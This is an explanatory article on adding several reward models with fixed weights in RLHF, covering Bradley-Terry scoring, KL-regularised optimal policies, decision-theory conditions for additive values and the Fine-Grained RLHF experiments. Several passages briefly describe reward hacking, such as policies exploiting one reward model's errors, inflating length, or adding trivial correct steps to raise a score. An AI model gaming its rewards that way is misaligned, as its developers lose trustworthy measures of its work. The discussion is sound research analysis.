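# Combining several reward models with fixed weights in language model alignment

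## How reward models are trained and added together

Aligning a language model means training it further, after it has learned to predict text, so that its answers suit the people who use it. People want an answer to be helpful, accurate and no longer than necessary, and not to help anyone do harm. A common way to train for all of these qualities at once is to score each one separately, multiply each score by a fixed number called a reward weight, add the products and train the model to raise the total. The weights set how much of a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another, but their practical effect depends on what the scores measure.

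### From comparisons to a score

Many of these scores come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions and collect comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the developers train the original model to write responses that score highly. The model being trained is called the policy, and mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

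In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons to train an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. In conversations about ordinary tasks, they picked the more helpful response. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round of collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but Bai and colleagues used these marks only to discard the weakest preferences and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight.

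To turn wins into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. It rises to 88% at two points and 99% at 4.6 points. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which equals 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the other.

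Bai and colleagues compared reward models' score gaps with raters' choices in held-out data. The model trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted the frequencies of those choices very well, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident. A reward model can therefore predict what raters will pick among responses like those in its training data, but these results don't show whether it measures how much the choice matters.

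### What a point of reward is worth

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to one prompt would change none of them. Raters never compare responses to different prompts, so their comparisons don't fix this constant, and it can differ from prompt to prompt and from one reward model to another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the lowest or the median of several models' scores is meaningless if their constants differ. They added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

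In a weighted sum, the constants add the same amount to the total for every response to a prompt, so they do not change the ranking of those responses. They can still hold useful information for comparing responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then subtracted from each score the average that the same reward model gave to other responses to that prompt, and selected again. The subtraction did not change any ranking within a prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops came from models trained only on comparisons, where the formula does not determine the constant. The constants therefore matter when filtering a dataset by score, but much less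 when training a policy, which involves comparing responses to the same prompt.

The unit of the scores is a harder problem, because it depends on how consistent the raters are. If a rater attaches a true value to each response but judges with random error, how often they pick the better response depends on the gap in value divided by the typical size of the error. The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for the size of the error, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that it is the special case in which the scale of the error equals one. A point of reward is therefore a multiple of the raters' own inconsistency. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the same observation about a user's weights on several rewards. The user's choices determine only each weight divided by a "temperature", which measures how erratic the choices are, because doubling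 the weights and the temperature together leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

A large gap in score therefore means that raters' choices are predictable, which may be because a great deal is at stake or merely because the difference is easy to see. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. In one pair, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response contains accurate health information and the other contains dangerous medical advice. Raters would pick the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would give both improvements the same size. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only such choices can be guaranteed to find the model its developer would most prefer, because developers with different priorities across prompts can produce exactly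 the same choices.

Their alternative was to have five raters state, for more than 25,000 pairs, how much money they would pay to move from one response to the other. On the resulting scale, replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures scored 6.34, while switching to a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" scored 0.13. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since the model trained on choices never saw the money scale. The raters also did not actually pay. The result still suggests that people can report the size of an improvement with some consistency, and that choices alone lose part of this information.

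The difference matters once a model is trained to increase its scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that raters would prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few readers would care which of the two they got, but their scores differ by 2.3 points. Under a standard training setup, that gap makes the better response's likelihood relative to the other ten times what it was before. Bai and colleagues (2022) used the score directly as the reward because earlier work had, though they wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so.

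A helpfulness score measures how predictably raters choose one response over another on helpfulness. A harmlessness score does the same for harmlessness, possibly with different raters, instructions and prompts, so the two scores have no shared unit. Other scores don't come from raters at all. A program that checks a mathematical answer may return 0 or 1, and a length score may count words. Some systems rescale the scores before combining them. *DARC* (2026), for example, divides each score by its spread among the candidate responses to each prompt. This gives the scores a common spread, but equal differences in two rescaled scores still might not be equally important. The reward weights therefore have to convert the units as well as express priorities.

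### Adding the scores

For a prompt x and a response y, the fixed weighted sum is

R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·r₂(x, y) + …

with the same reward weights for all prompts and throughout training. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes a weighted sum as the typical way to combine several reward models, with weights that are never negative, add up to one and reflect the relative importance of each objective. Without a shared unit that last reading is too generous. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 treat a point of each score equally, which is not the same as treating the two qualities equally.

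Developers rarely maximise R alone, because a reward model is only reliable near the kind of text it learned from. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task, identical except for their random starting conditions. All had much the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two of them, built on separately pretrained networks, each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful dialogue. A policy that trains hard against one such model can drift toward responses that only this model rates highly. The usual brake is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started from:

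maximise: average of R(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can exploit a reward model's errors but does not correct them.

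This problem has an exact solution. Lambert derives it for a single reward, and Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give it for a weighted sum:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π₀) − R/β, or equivalently log(π / (π₀·exp(R/β))). The factor Z(x) rescales π₀·exp(R/β) so that its probabilities add up to one. The average is then the KL divergence between π and this rescaled distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the rescaled distribution.

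For two responses A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and so do any constants that the reward models add for that prompt:

new odds of A to B = old odds × exp((w₁·gap₁ + w₂·gap₂) / β)

where each gap is A's score minus B's.

Suppose someone asks about mixing cleaning products. Response A gives a detailed answer, and response B gives a short warning. The starting model is equally likely to produce either. A scores 2 points higher than B on helpfulness, so 88% of raters judging helpfulness would choose A. It scores 3 points lower on harmlessness, so 95% of raters judging harmlessness would choose B.

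| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Weighted gap, A minus B | Odds of A to B, β = 0.5 | Odds of A to B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 to 2.7 | 1 to 148 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | +0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 148 to 1 |

Moving a tenth of the weight in either direction from the balance point has a mild effect when the KL penalty coefficient β is large and an overwhelming effect when it is small. The formula depends only on the ratio of the weights to β, so halving all the weights and β together leaves the result unchanged.

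The same example shows the effect of the missing unit. If the harmlessness raters become twice as consistent while response A stays just as dangerous, the harmlessness gap doubles to 6 points. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with β = 0.5, the odds go from even to about 11 to 1 against A. To restore the old balance, a developer would have to change the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, even though nobody's values have changed.

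Real training runs do not reach this optimum exactly, and some hardly approach it. Bai and colleagues set their version of β to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds by e^1000 for every point of difference in score, and the policy would give only its top-scoring response to each prompt. In practice, the developers stop training long before that. The formula shows which way the weights push a policy, but how far the policy moves also depends on the training algorithm and on when training ends.

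### Three uses of the weights

Developers can apply the weights at different stages. The simplest method is to fix them before training and optimise the weighted sum of the rewards. This produces one policy for one set of weights, so a different balance requires training again. Parameter interpolation avoids most of this retraining. Developers fine-tune one copy of the starting model on each reward, then take an average of the copies' parameters using the reward weights. A third method lets the user choose the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for instance, uses a single policy that takes the user's weights as input along with the prompt, so the balance can change between requests without retraining.

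*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most studies reduce several rewards to a single number. It also lists alternatives to adding rewards with fixed weights, which either change the weights during training or replace the plain sum with another formula.

Researchers compare policies on several scores using the Pareto front, the set of attainable results in which no score can rise without another falling. Shi and colleagues, for example, estimated fronts for summary quality and faithfulness by trying eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and plotting the resulting scores. Changing the unit of one score stretches its axis and alters the curve's shape, but not which policies lie on it. Picking a point on the curve still requires judging how much of one quality is worth giving up for another.

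## What a fixed weighted sum assumes about values

A developer who trains on a fixed weighted sum decides once how to trade objectives off against each other and applies that decision to every response. Decision theorists studied the same problem long before language models existed. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) treated it as central to choosing between conflicting objectives in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976. Others worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a sum to represent them. Four conditions matter for reward models, and a developer can accept some of them and reject others.

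| Condition | What it requires | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | The ranking of responses on some qualities does not depend on the level of the qualities they share | v₁(r₁) + v₂(r₂) + v₃(r₃) for ranking single responses (two qualities need a further condition) |
| Additive independence | The value of a gamble over responses depends only on the chances of each score taken separately | u₁(r₁) + u₂(r₂) for ranking gambles by their average |
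| Constant trade-off rate | A point of one score always makes up for the same number of points of another | w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ for ranking single responses |
| Same rate for every prompt | That number does not change with the prompt | One set of reward weights for all prompts |

The functions v and u can be nonlinear, so the first two conditions allow many sums other than a weighted sum of the raw scores. Only the weighted sum satisfies both additive independence and a constant trade-off rate.

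### Preferential independence

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one is detailed and the other is brief. A reader may prefer the detailed answer when both are correct, but the brief one when both are wrong, because it wastes less time. This violates preferential independence, since the reader's preference between detail and brevity depends on accuracy. No fixed weighted sum of accuracy, detail and brevity can reproduce both choices, because equal accuracy scores add the same amount to both totals and so can't change which answer ranks higher.

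Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), trace the independence condition to economists of the 1940s who studied how consumers value bundles of goods. For these economists, the condition meant that the amount of one good that makes up for a small loss of another must not depend on how much of a third good the consumer has. Fishburn and Wakker note that the condition became best known through later work, including a 1960 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu.

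On a graph with one quality on each axis, an indifference curve joins responses that the developer values equally. The developer's preferences have the form v₁(r₁) + v₂(r₂) if stretching and squeezing the two axes can turn all the indifference curves into parallel straight lines. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983, a reprint of the 1960 paper) relies on a theorem about when this is possible. A developer who adds raw reward scores assumes that the curves are already straight and parallel.

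With three or more qualities that all matter, preferential independence is almost enough for the additive form, and the remaining requirements are technical. With only two, such as helpfulness and safety, it is much weaker, requiring only that more of each is better at every level of the other. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, therefore add a requirement for two qualities called the Thomsen condition. Cordone (2024), in *Decision Methods and Models*, gives a condition with the same role that is easier to picture. The trade-off rate between helpfulness and safety may vary, but moving from one level of helpfulness to another must multiply it by the same factor at every level of safety. A developer with only helpfulness and safety scores therefore has more to check than one with three scores.

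Even the weak version can fail. Suppose two responses to a request for a poison recipe have the same very low harmlessness score, and one is clearer and more complete. A positive weight on helpfulness ranks the clearer recipe higher, but many developers would prefer the model to give the muddled one.

The component functions also have to be compatible with one another. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot answer the complaint that an additive model is arbitrary by saying that analysts assess the functions precisely so that additivity holds. Reward models are trained on separate sets of comparisons, usually without any such step. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) recounts a related disagreement between two decision analysts, Dyer and Smith, about a study in which project teams agreed on the shape of a value function for each attribute and analysts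 then weighted and added the functions. Smith asked whether preferential independence wasn't enough to justify the sum. Dyer agreed that it was, but had a reservation about value functions that people define independently, a description that clearly fits separately trained reward models.

### Additive independence and the two gambles

Fishburn (1965) points out in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions* that trade-off curves involve no gambles. In training, however, a policy samples its responses at random and the developer maximises the average reward, so the reward has to rank gambles over responses as well as single responses.

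In another paper of 1965, *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn observed that most procedures for rating people and products by several criteria rely on a notion of independence, often implicitly, and that nobody had defined it satisfactorily for gambles. He defined it through indifference between special pairs of gambles and proved that a person who is indifferent in all such pairs has an additive utility function. For helpfulness and safety, one such pair is:

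- Gamble 1: an even chance of a response that is helpful and safe or one that is unhelpful and unsafe.
- Gamble 2: an even chance of a response that is helpful and unsafe or one that is unhelpful and safe.

Write H and h for the high and low helpfulness scores, and S and s for the high and low safety scores. The expected weighted rewards are

½(w₁H + w₂S) + ½(w₁h + w₂s) = ½(w₁H + w₂s) + ½(w₁h + w₂S)

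Both sides contain half of each score, so the two gambles are equal for any weights. Changing the weights cannot separate them.

A developer may well prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. The bad outcome in gamble 1 is an unsafe answer that is too poor to be of much use. The bad outcome in gamble 2 is a competent answer to a dangerous request, and it is more dangerous because it is competent. Suppose the developer values the helpful and safe response at 1, the unhelpful and safe one at 0.5, the helpful and unsafe one at 0.1, and the unhelpful and unsafe one at 0. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.5 and gamble 2 is worth 0.3.

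Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe a weaker condition that allows for such preferences. The developer's ranking of gambles on helpfulness must not depend on the level of safety, as long as that level is fixed, and the same must hold with the two qualities reversed. The utility function then has the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1. In the example, k₁ is 0.1, k₂ is 0.5 and k is 8, so the last term adds 0.4 when a response is both helpful and safe. A positive k means that the qualities are complements, each worth more in the presence of the other. A negative k means that they are substitutes. A developer whose main fear is a response with nothing to recommend it would have a negative k and prefer gamble 2, where every response has at least one virtue. The sum is correct only when k is zero.

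The test takes little effort to run. Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest fixing three or four evenly spaced levels of each quality and checking whether the indifference holds across the resulting grid. Four levels of each give 36 pairs of gambles. Some prompts leave part of the grid empty, and a developer can only imagine the missing responses. For example, no response to a request for a poison recipe is both fully helpful and fully safe.

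During training, a weighted sum gives a one-point gain in helpfulness the same reward whether the response is dangerous or safe. Average scores also don't distinguish a policy that behaves like gamble 1 from one that behaves like gamble 2. Both policies have the same average helpfulness and safety, so they occupy the same point on a plot of the Pareto front. To tell them apart, a developer has to count how often each combination of helpfulness and safety scores occurs.

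### A constant trade-off rate

With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, one point of helpfulness makes up for 1.5 points of safety, however safe or unsafe the response already is. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a person who does not trade at a constant rate. This person prefers three pairs of trousers and no jacket to three jackets and no trousers, but also prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. With constant weights, the first preference means that a pair of trousers counts for more than a jacket, so six pairs of trousers would have to be better than three of each. An additive score can still fit both preferences if each extra garment of one kind adds less than the one before, as in 1.1·√trousers + √jackets.

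Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, object to constant rates in reward models on similar grounds. They describe two responses with the same total reward, one dangerously harmful and the other acceptable on both rewards. Small gains on several rewards can hide an extremely low score on another. Policies also receive as much reward for improving a satisfactory score as for improving an unacceptable one. Sounderpandian (1991) says an additive value function requires roughly "total substitutability among the decision criteria", which is a strong assumption to make about harm.

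A constant rate can also rule out compromises. Take a borderline request with three possible responses, scored on helpfulness and safety:

- a full answer, (3, −2)
- a partial answer, (0.7, −0.1)
- a refusal, (−1, 2)

The partial answer is more helpful than the refusal and safer than the full answer, so a developer might reasonably want it. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety, the totals are 5w − 2 for the full answer, 0.8w − 0.1 for the partial answer and 2 − 3w for the refusal. The partial answer beats the full answer only when w is below 0.45 and beats the refusal only when w is above 0.55, so no weight gives it the highest total. As w rises past 0.5, where the weights are equal, the policy's best response switches directly from the refusal to the full answer.

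The reason is that the two choices require different trade-off rates. Moving from the refusal to the partial answer gains 1.7 points of helpfulness and loses 2.1 of safety, which is worthwhile only if a point of helpfulness is worth at least 1.24 points of safety. Preferring the partial answer to the full one makes sense only if a point of helpfulness is worth less than 0.83 points of safety. A developer who cares more about safety as responses become less safe can hold both preferences, but no constant trade-off rate satisfies both conditions.

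One such developer values a response at helpfulness − e^(−safety). The full answer is then worth −4.4, the refusal −1.1 and the partial answer −0.4, so the developer prefers the partial answer. The trade-off rate between helpfulness and safety is no longer constant, but the value function is still a sum of one term for each quality, and a developer who averages it over gambles is still indifferent between the two gambles above.

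A weighted sum can select a compromise only if the compromise lies above the straight line between the two extremes. If the partial answer had scored (1.2, 0.2), for example, it would have won for all weights between 0.45 and 0.55. Its actual score of (0.7, −0.1) is below the line, whose midpoint, (1, 0), is better on both scores. A policy that tosses a coin between answering in full and refusing would therefore have higher average helpfulness and higher average safety than one that always gives the partial answer.

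### How a KL penalty softens the flip

Without a KL penalty, the best policy refuses every time at a weight of 0.499 and answers in full every time at 0.501. The table shows the optimal policy under a KL penalty, assuming the starting model gives the three responses equally often. Each policy column lists the chances of a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal, in that order.

| Weight on helpfulness | Total: full | Total: partial | Total: refusal | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
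|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 22%, 28%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 35%, 29%, 35% | 47%, 6%, 47% |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 50%, 27%, 23% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

At β = 1 the jump becomes a gentle slope. At β = 0.1 it is steep again.

The partial answer keeps a share of responses in this table only because the starting model already gave it. A KL penalty preserves the starting model's tendencies, including any tendency to compromise, but adds no reward for compromising. If the starting model had given the partial answer 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, the partial answer would still make up 55% of responses at equal weights and β = 1, but only 17% at β = 0.1. Whatever the weights, training raises the odds of at least one of the extreme answers relative to the partial one.

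### The same rate for every prompt

Two competing responses always share a prompt, so using the same weights everywhere is a form of preferential independence with the prompt as the shared quality. If a response with scores (3, −2) beats one with scores (−1, 2) when the user asks about cleaning products, a response with the first pair of scores must also beat one with the second when the user asks for a birthday poem, help with a tax return or advice about a child's fever. A developer can test this assumption by keeping the two pairs of scores fixed, changing the prompt and asking which response the model should give.

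Whether the weights should differ between a poem and a question about a fever depends on what the scores measure. If a point of harmlessness meant the same expected amount of harm everywhere, the scores would already reflect the difference in stakes, and one set of weights could serve for both. Scores learned from comparisons do not have this property, so a fixed weight may penalize a mildly rude line in a poem as heavily as a dangerous dose in advice about a fever. The theorems of Debreu and Fishburn do not settle the question, because they concern one person's preferences over one set of alternatives and do not address whether those preferences stay the same when the situation changes.

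### Harsanyi's theorem

The best theoretical argument for adding comes from welfare economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered a group of people who each rank gambles by expected utility. He assumed that the group's ranking also follows expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are (a Pareto condition). He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers any gamble that some members prefer and none opposes, the weights are positive.

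The proof begins with the expected utility that a gamble gives each member. By the Pareto condition, the group's valuation can depend only on the list of these numbers. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles, and the same must hold for the group. The function from the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, which makes it linear apart from a constant.

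The same argument applies if we replace the members with qualities, so that one evaluator cares only about helpfulness and another only about safety. The two gambles offer the first evaluator the same chances of a helpful response and the second the same chances of a safe one. Both evaluators are indifferent, so the developer must be too. If the scores are the evaluators' utilities, both also prefer a coin toss between the full answer and the refusal to the partial answer, because the coin toss averages 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while the partial answer scores 0.7 and −0.1. The developer must then prefer the coin toss as well, and a coin toss can only be better than the partial answer if at least one of its two outcomes is. On this view, the sum correctly rules out the partial answer, and a developer who still wants it has to give up either expected utility or the Pareto condition.

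The Pareto condition is the easier one to give up. It has moral force when applied to people, because if nobody minds which gamble the group takes, nobody has grounds to complain. Helpfulness and safety are not people, and a single developer can care about how they combine. Fishburn and Wakker recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected-utility theory, justified combining gambles by noting that their outcomes are mutually exclusive, so one outcome cannot complement another as a left shoe complements a right one. This argument holds for gambles but not for the helpfulness and safety of a single response, which occur together. The theorem is more persuasive when the reward models stand for different people, such as users who want an answer and third parties whom it might hurt. However, the raters who supply harmlessness comparisons are seldom those third parties.

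Harsanyi's theorem also concerns utilities measured with gambles. Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain that an analyst sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then looks for the chance p at which the person is indifferent between an intermediate outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The utility of the intermediate outcome is p. Bradley-Terry scores come from raters' choices between pairs of definite responses, without any gambles.

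Bradley-Terry scores can differ widely from utilities. Suppose raters choose a cautious answer over a harmful one 88% of the time, and an excellent answer over the cautious one 88% of the time. If the harmful answer scores 0, the cautious one scores about 2 and the excellent one about 4, so the cautious answer is halfway between the other two. The same raters might give up the cautious answer for a gamble between the other two only if the excellent one had at least a 90% chance. On a utility scale from 0 for the harmful answer to 1 for the excellent one, the cautious answer would then be at 0.9. The scores would match the utilities only if raters' errors had the same typical size, measured in utility, for every pair, which the comparisons can't establish.

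This also removes the apparent conflict with the developer who wanted the partial answer. That developer's utility for safety is −e^(−safety), and adding it to helpfulness satisfies every condition of Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem supports adding utilities, so it supports adding reward scores only to the extent that the scores are utilities. Asking raters about gambles would address this problem directly but imperfectly, since Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that the utilities inferred from people's answers depend systematically on the probabilities in the questions.

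Even with perfect utilities, the theorem establishes that suitable weights exist but not what they are, so the developer still has to choose them. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) wrote in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* that there is "no magic formula" for such trade-offs.

### When a sum is good enough

A more modest defence is that a fixed weighted sum works as a local approximation. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so any smooth value function is nearly a weighted sum close to a given point. The right weights are proportional to how fast the value rises with each score at that point, and their ratio is the local trade-off rate. For the developer who values helpfulness − e^(−safety), equal weights are right at a safety score of 0. Between −0.2 and 0.2, a point of safety is worth between 1.22 and 0.82 points of helpfulness, so equal weights are still a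 fair approximation. Between −2 and 2, the range in the example, a point of safety is worth between 7.4 and 0.14 points of helpfulness.

Developers can also inspect the trained language model and change the weights if they dislike the result, so they need not believe that the weights are right in every case. Bouyssou and Pirlot add that a simple model has an advantage when the people supplying the judgements have a limited ability to make them. Most people can say whether a language model has become too cautious, but few could describe a nonlinear function of five qualities.

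This defence weakens as the scores of competing responses differ more widely. For a question about history, most of the responses a model samples may be similarly safe and differ mainly in clarity and detail, so a weighted sum will usually rank them sensibly. For a dangerous request, the same model may sample both a refusal and a full set of instructions. A strong KL penalty limits how much the probabilities of these responses change, but it does not bring their scores closer together.

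## Relevance, factuality and completeness: three reward models for question answering

In an early example of adding reward models together, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a question-answering model on a fixed weighted sum of three scores, then varied one weight and removed each score in turn. Their method, described in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* and called Fine-Grained RLHF, is now dated. The policy, T5-large, is tiny by today's standards, and the reward models learned from errors that people had marked by hand. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes such annotation as an early proof of concept that cannot scale to the data volumes of modern training. The experiments are still useful because they show how each score affected the answers.

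### Three scores for one answer

The policy had to answer an ambiguous factual question in a few sentences, using Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A good answer included the fact and some background. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on 1,000 examples, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in its answers to other questions. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence and factuality by sentence.

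| Reward model | What it detects | Text it scores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Each sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 |
| Factuality | Claims that are wrong or that the passages do not support | Each sentence | +1 or −1 |
| Completeness | Missing information | The whole answer | Any number |

Only the completeness model learned from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Wu and colleagues generated these comparisons automatically by checking which passage sentences each answer used and matching them against those used in a worker's corrected answer. Copying more of the right passages therefore tends to raise the completeness score.

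None of the three models was very accurate. On held-out answers, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues read 20 of the relevance model's mistakes and found that all 20 concerned background information, whose relevance readers are most likely to disagree about.

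The policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and receives each score at the last token of the text it covers:

reward at token t = Σₖ wₖ · (score from model k, if a segment it scores ends at t) − β · log(π(t) / π₀(t))

The last term is the KL penalty, here with β = 0.3. The reward weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Leaving out the penalty and adding up the tokens gives the total for an answer:

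R = 0.3 · (relevant − irrelevant sub-sentences) + 0.5 · (correct − faulty sentences) + 0.3 · completeness

Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and searched for the relevance and completeness weights between 0 and 0.5. They chose values that balanced the three rewards and let all of them rise during training. They did not use readers' views on how much relevance a more complete answer is worth.

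### Why equal weights were not equal

Relevance and completeness have the same weight, but the policy collects the relevance reward after every sub-sentence and the completeness reward only once. The annotated answers had about 5.4 sub-sentences each (15,438 in 2,835 answers). Replacing one irrelevant sub-sentence with a relevant one raises the total by 0.6, as much as two extra points of completeness. Replacing all of them raises it by 3.2, which would take almost 11 points of completeness. That is far more than the completeness score ever moved on average: across the policies that Wu and colleagues trained, the averages ran from about −0.2 to 0.7. (The comparison takes the completeness score at face value, since Wu and colleagues do not report rescaling it.)

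Scoring by the segment also makes length itself affect the reward. Suppose someone asks when France joined the American Revolutionary War, and the policy answers, "France allied itself with the colonists in 1778." It could add a second sentence: "Spain later sent help as well, which left Britain without allies." If the relevance model rejects both sub-sentences, the factuality model accepts the sentence, and the completeness score rises by one point, the total goes up by 0.2. The policy could instead write, "Spain later sent help as well, and so did the Dutch, which left Britain without allies." This version has three irrelevant sub-sentences, so with the same factuality and completeness scores, adding it lowers the total by 0.1.

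The table compares this with a scheme that averages the relevance and factuality scores over the answer before applying the same weights.

| Scoring | Irrelevant sub-sentences added | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the segment | 2 | −0.60 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| By the segment | 3 | −0.90 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Averaged | 2 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
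| Averaged | 3 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.15 |

If factuality is averaged over the answer, adding a second correct sentence doesn't raise the score, because the first answer was already fully correct. The same weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 therefore set different priorities depending on how often each score is given. When each segment is scored separately, the balance also depends on the answer's length. A ten-point rise in the percentage of relevant sub-sentences offsets twice as large a drop in completeness in an answer with ten sub-sentences as in one with five.

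Frequent scoring need not have this effect. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity of the text so far. These rewards add up to the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end, so splitting the text into more sentences earns no extra reward. The sentence-level reward still worked better than a single score at the end. The toxicity of the worst of four samples averaged 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single score, and the text was slightly more fluent.

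The timing of rewards also matters. Wu and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which credits each token with the rewards that come after it but shrinks the credit by at least 5% for every token in between. The completeness reward comes at the end, so a token 50 places earlier receives at most 8% of it directly. The rest of the credit depends on a second network that predicts future rewards, possibly poorly. Relevance rewards arrive within a clause or so, so they depend much less on this network.

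Later systems had the same problem in more extreme forms. In *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), almost every token earned a reward of zero or more, and responses grew uncontrollably until the developers moved the whole reward to the final token. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports the opposite failure in mathematical reasoning. Subtracting an average reward for each step penalised solutions with more steps, and the model eventually wrote everything as one enormous step. Rewarding the share of correct steps, instead of summing rewards over steps, removes the direct reward for length. In *ScalePRM*, for instance, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that gives a weight of 0.4 to this share and 0.6 to a verdict on the whole solution. However, a model can still raise the share by adding trivial correct steps. Eight such steps would raise the share from 50% to 90% in a solution with one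 wrong step out of two.

### Changing the relevance weight

To test whether the weights could adapt the policy to different users, Wu and colleagues trained it with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and kept the other two weights fixed. In the table, relevance is the share of sub-sentences in which the relevance reward model found no error, and factuality is the share of sentences in which the factuality reward model found none.

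| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.63 |

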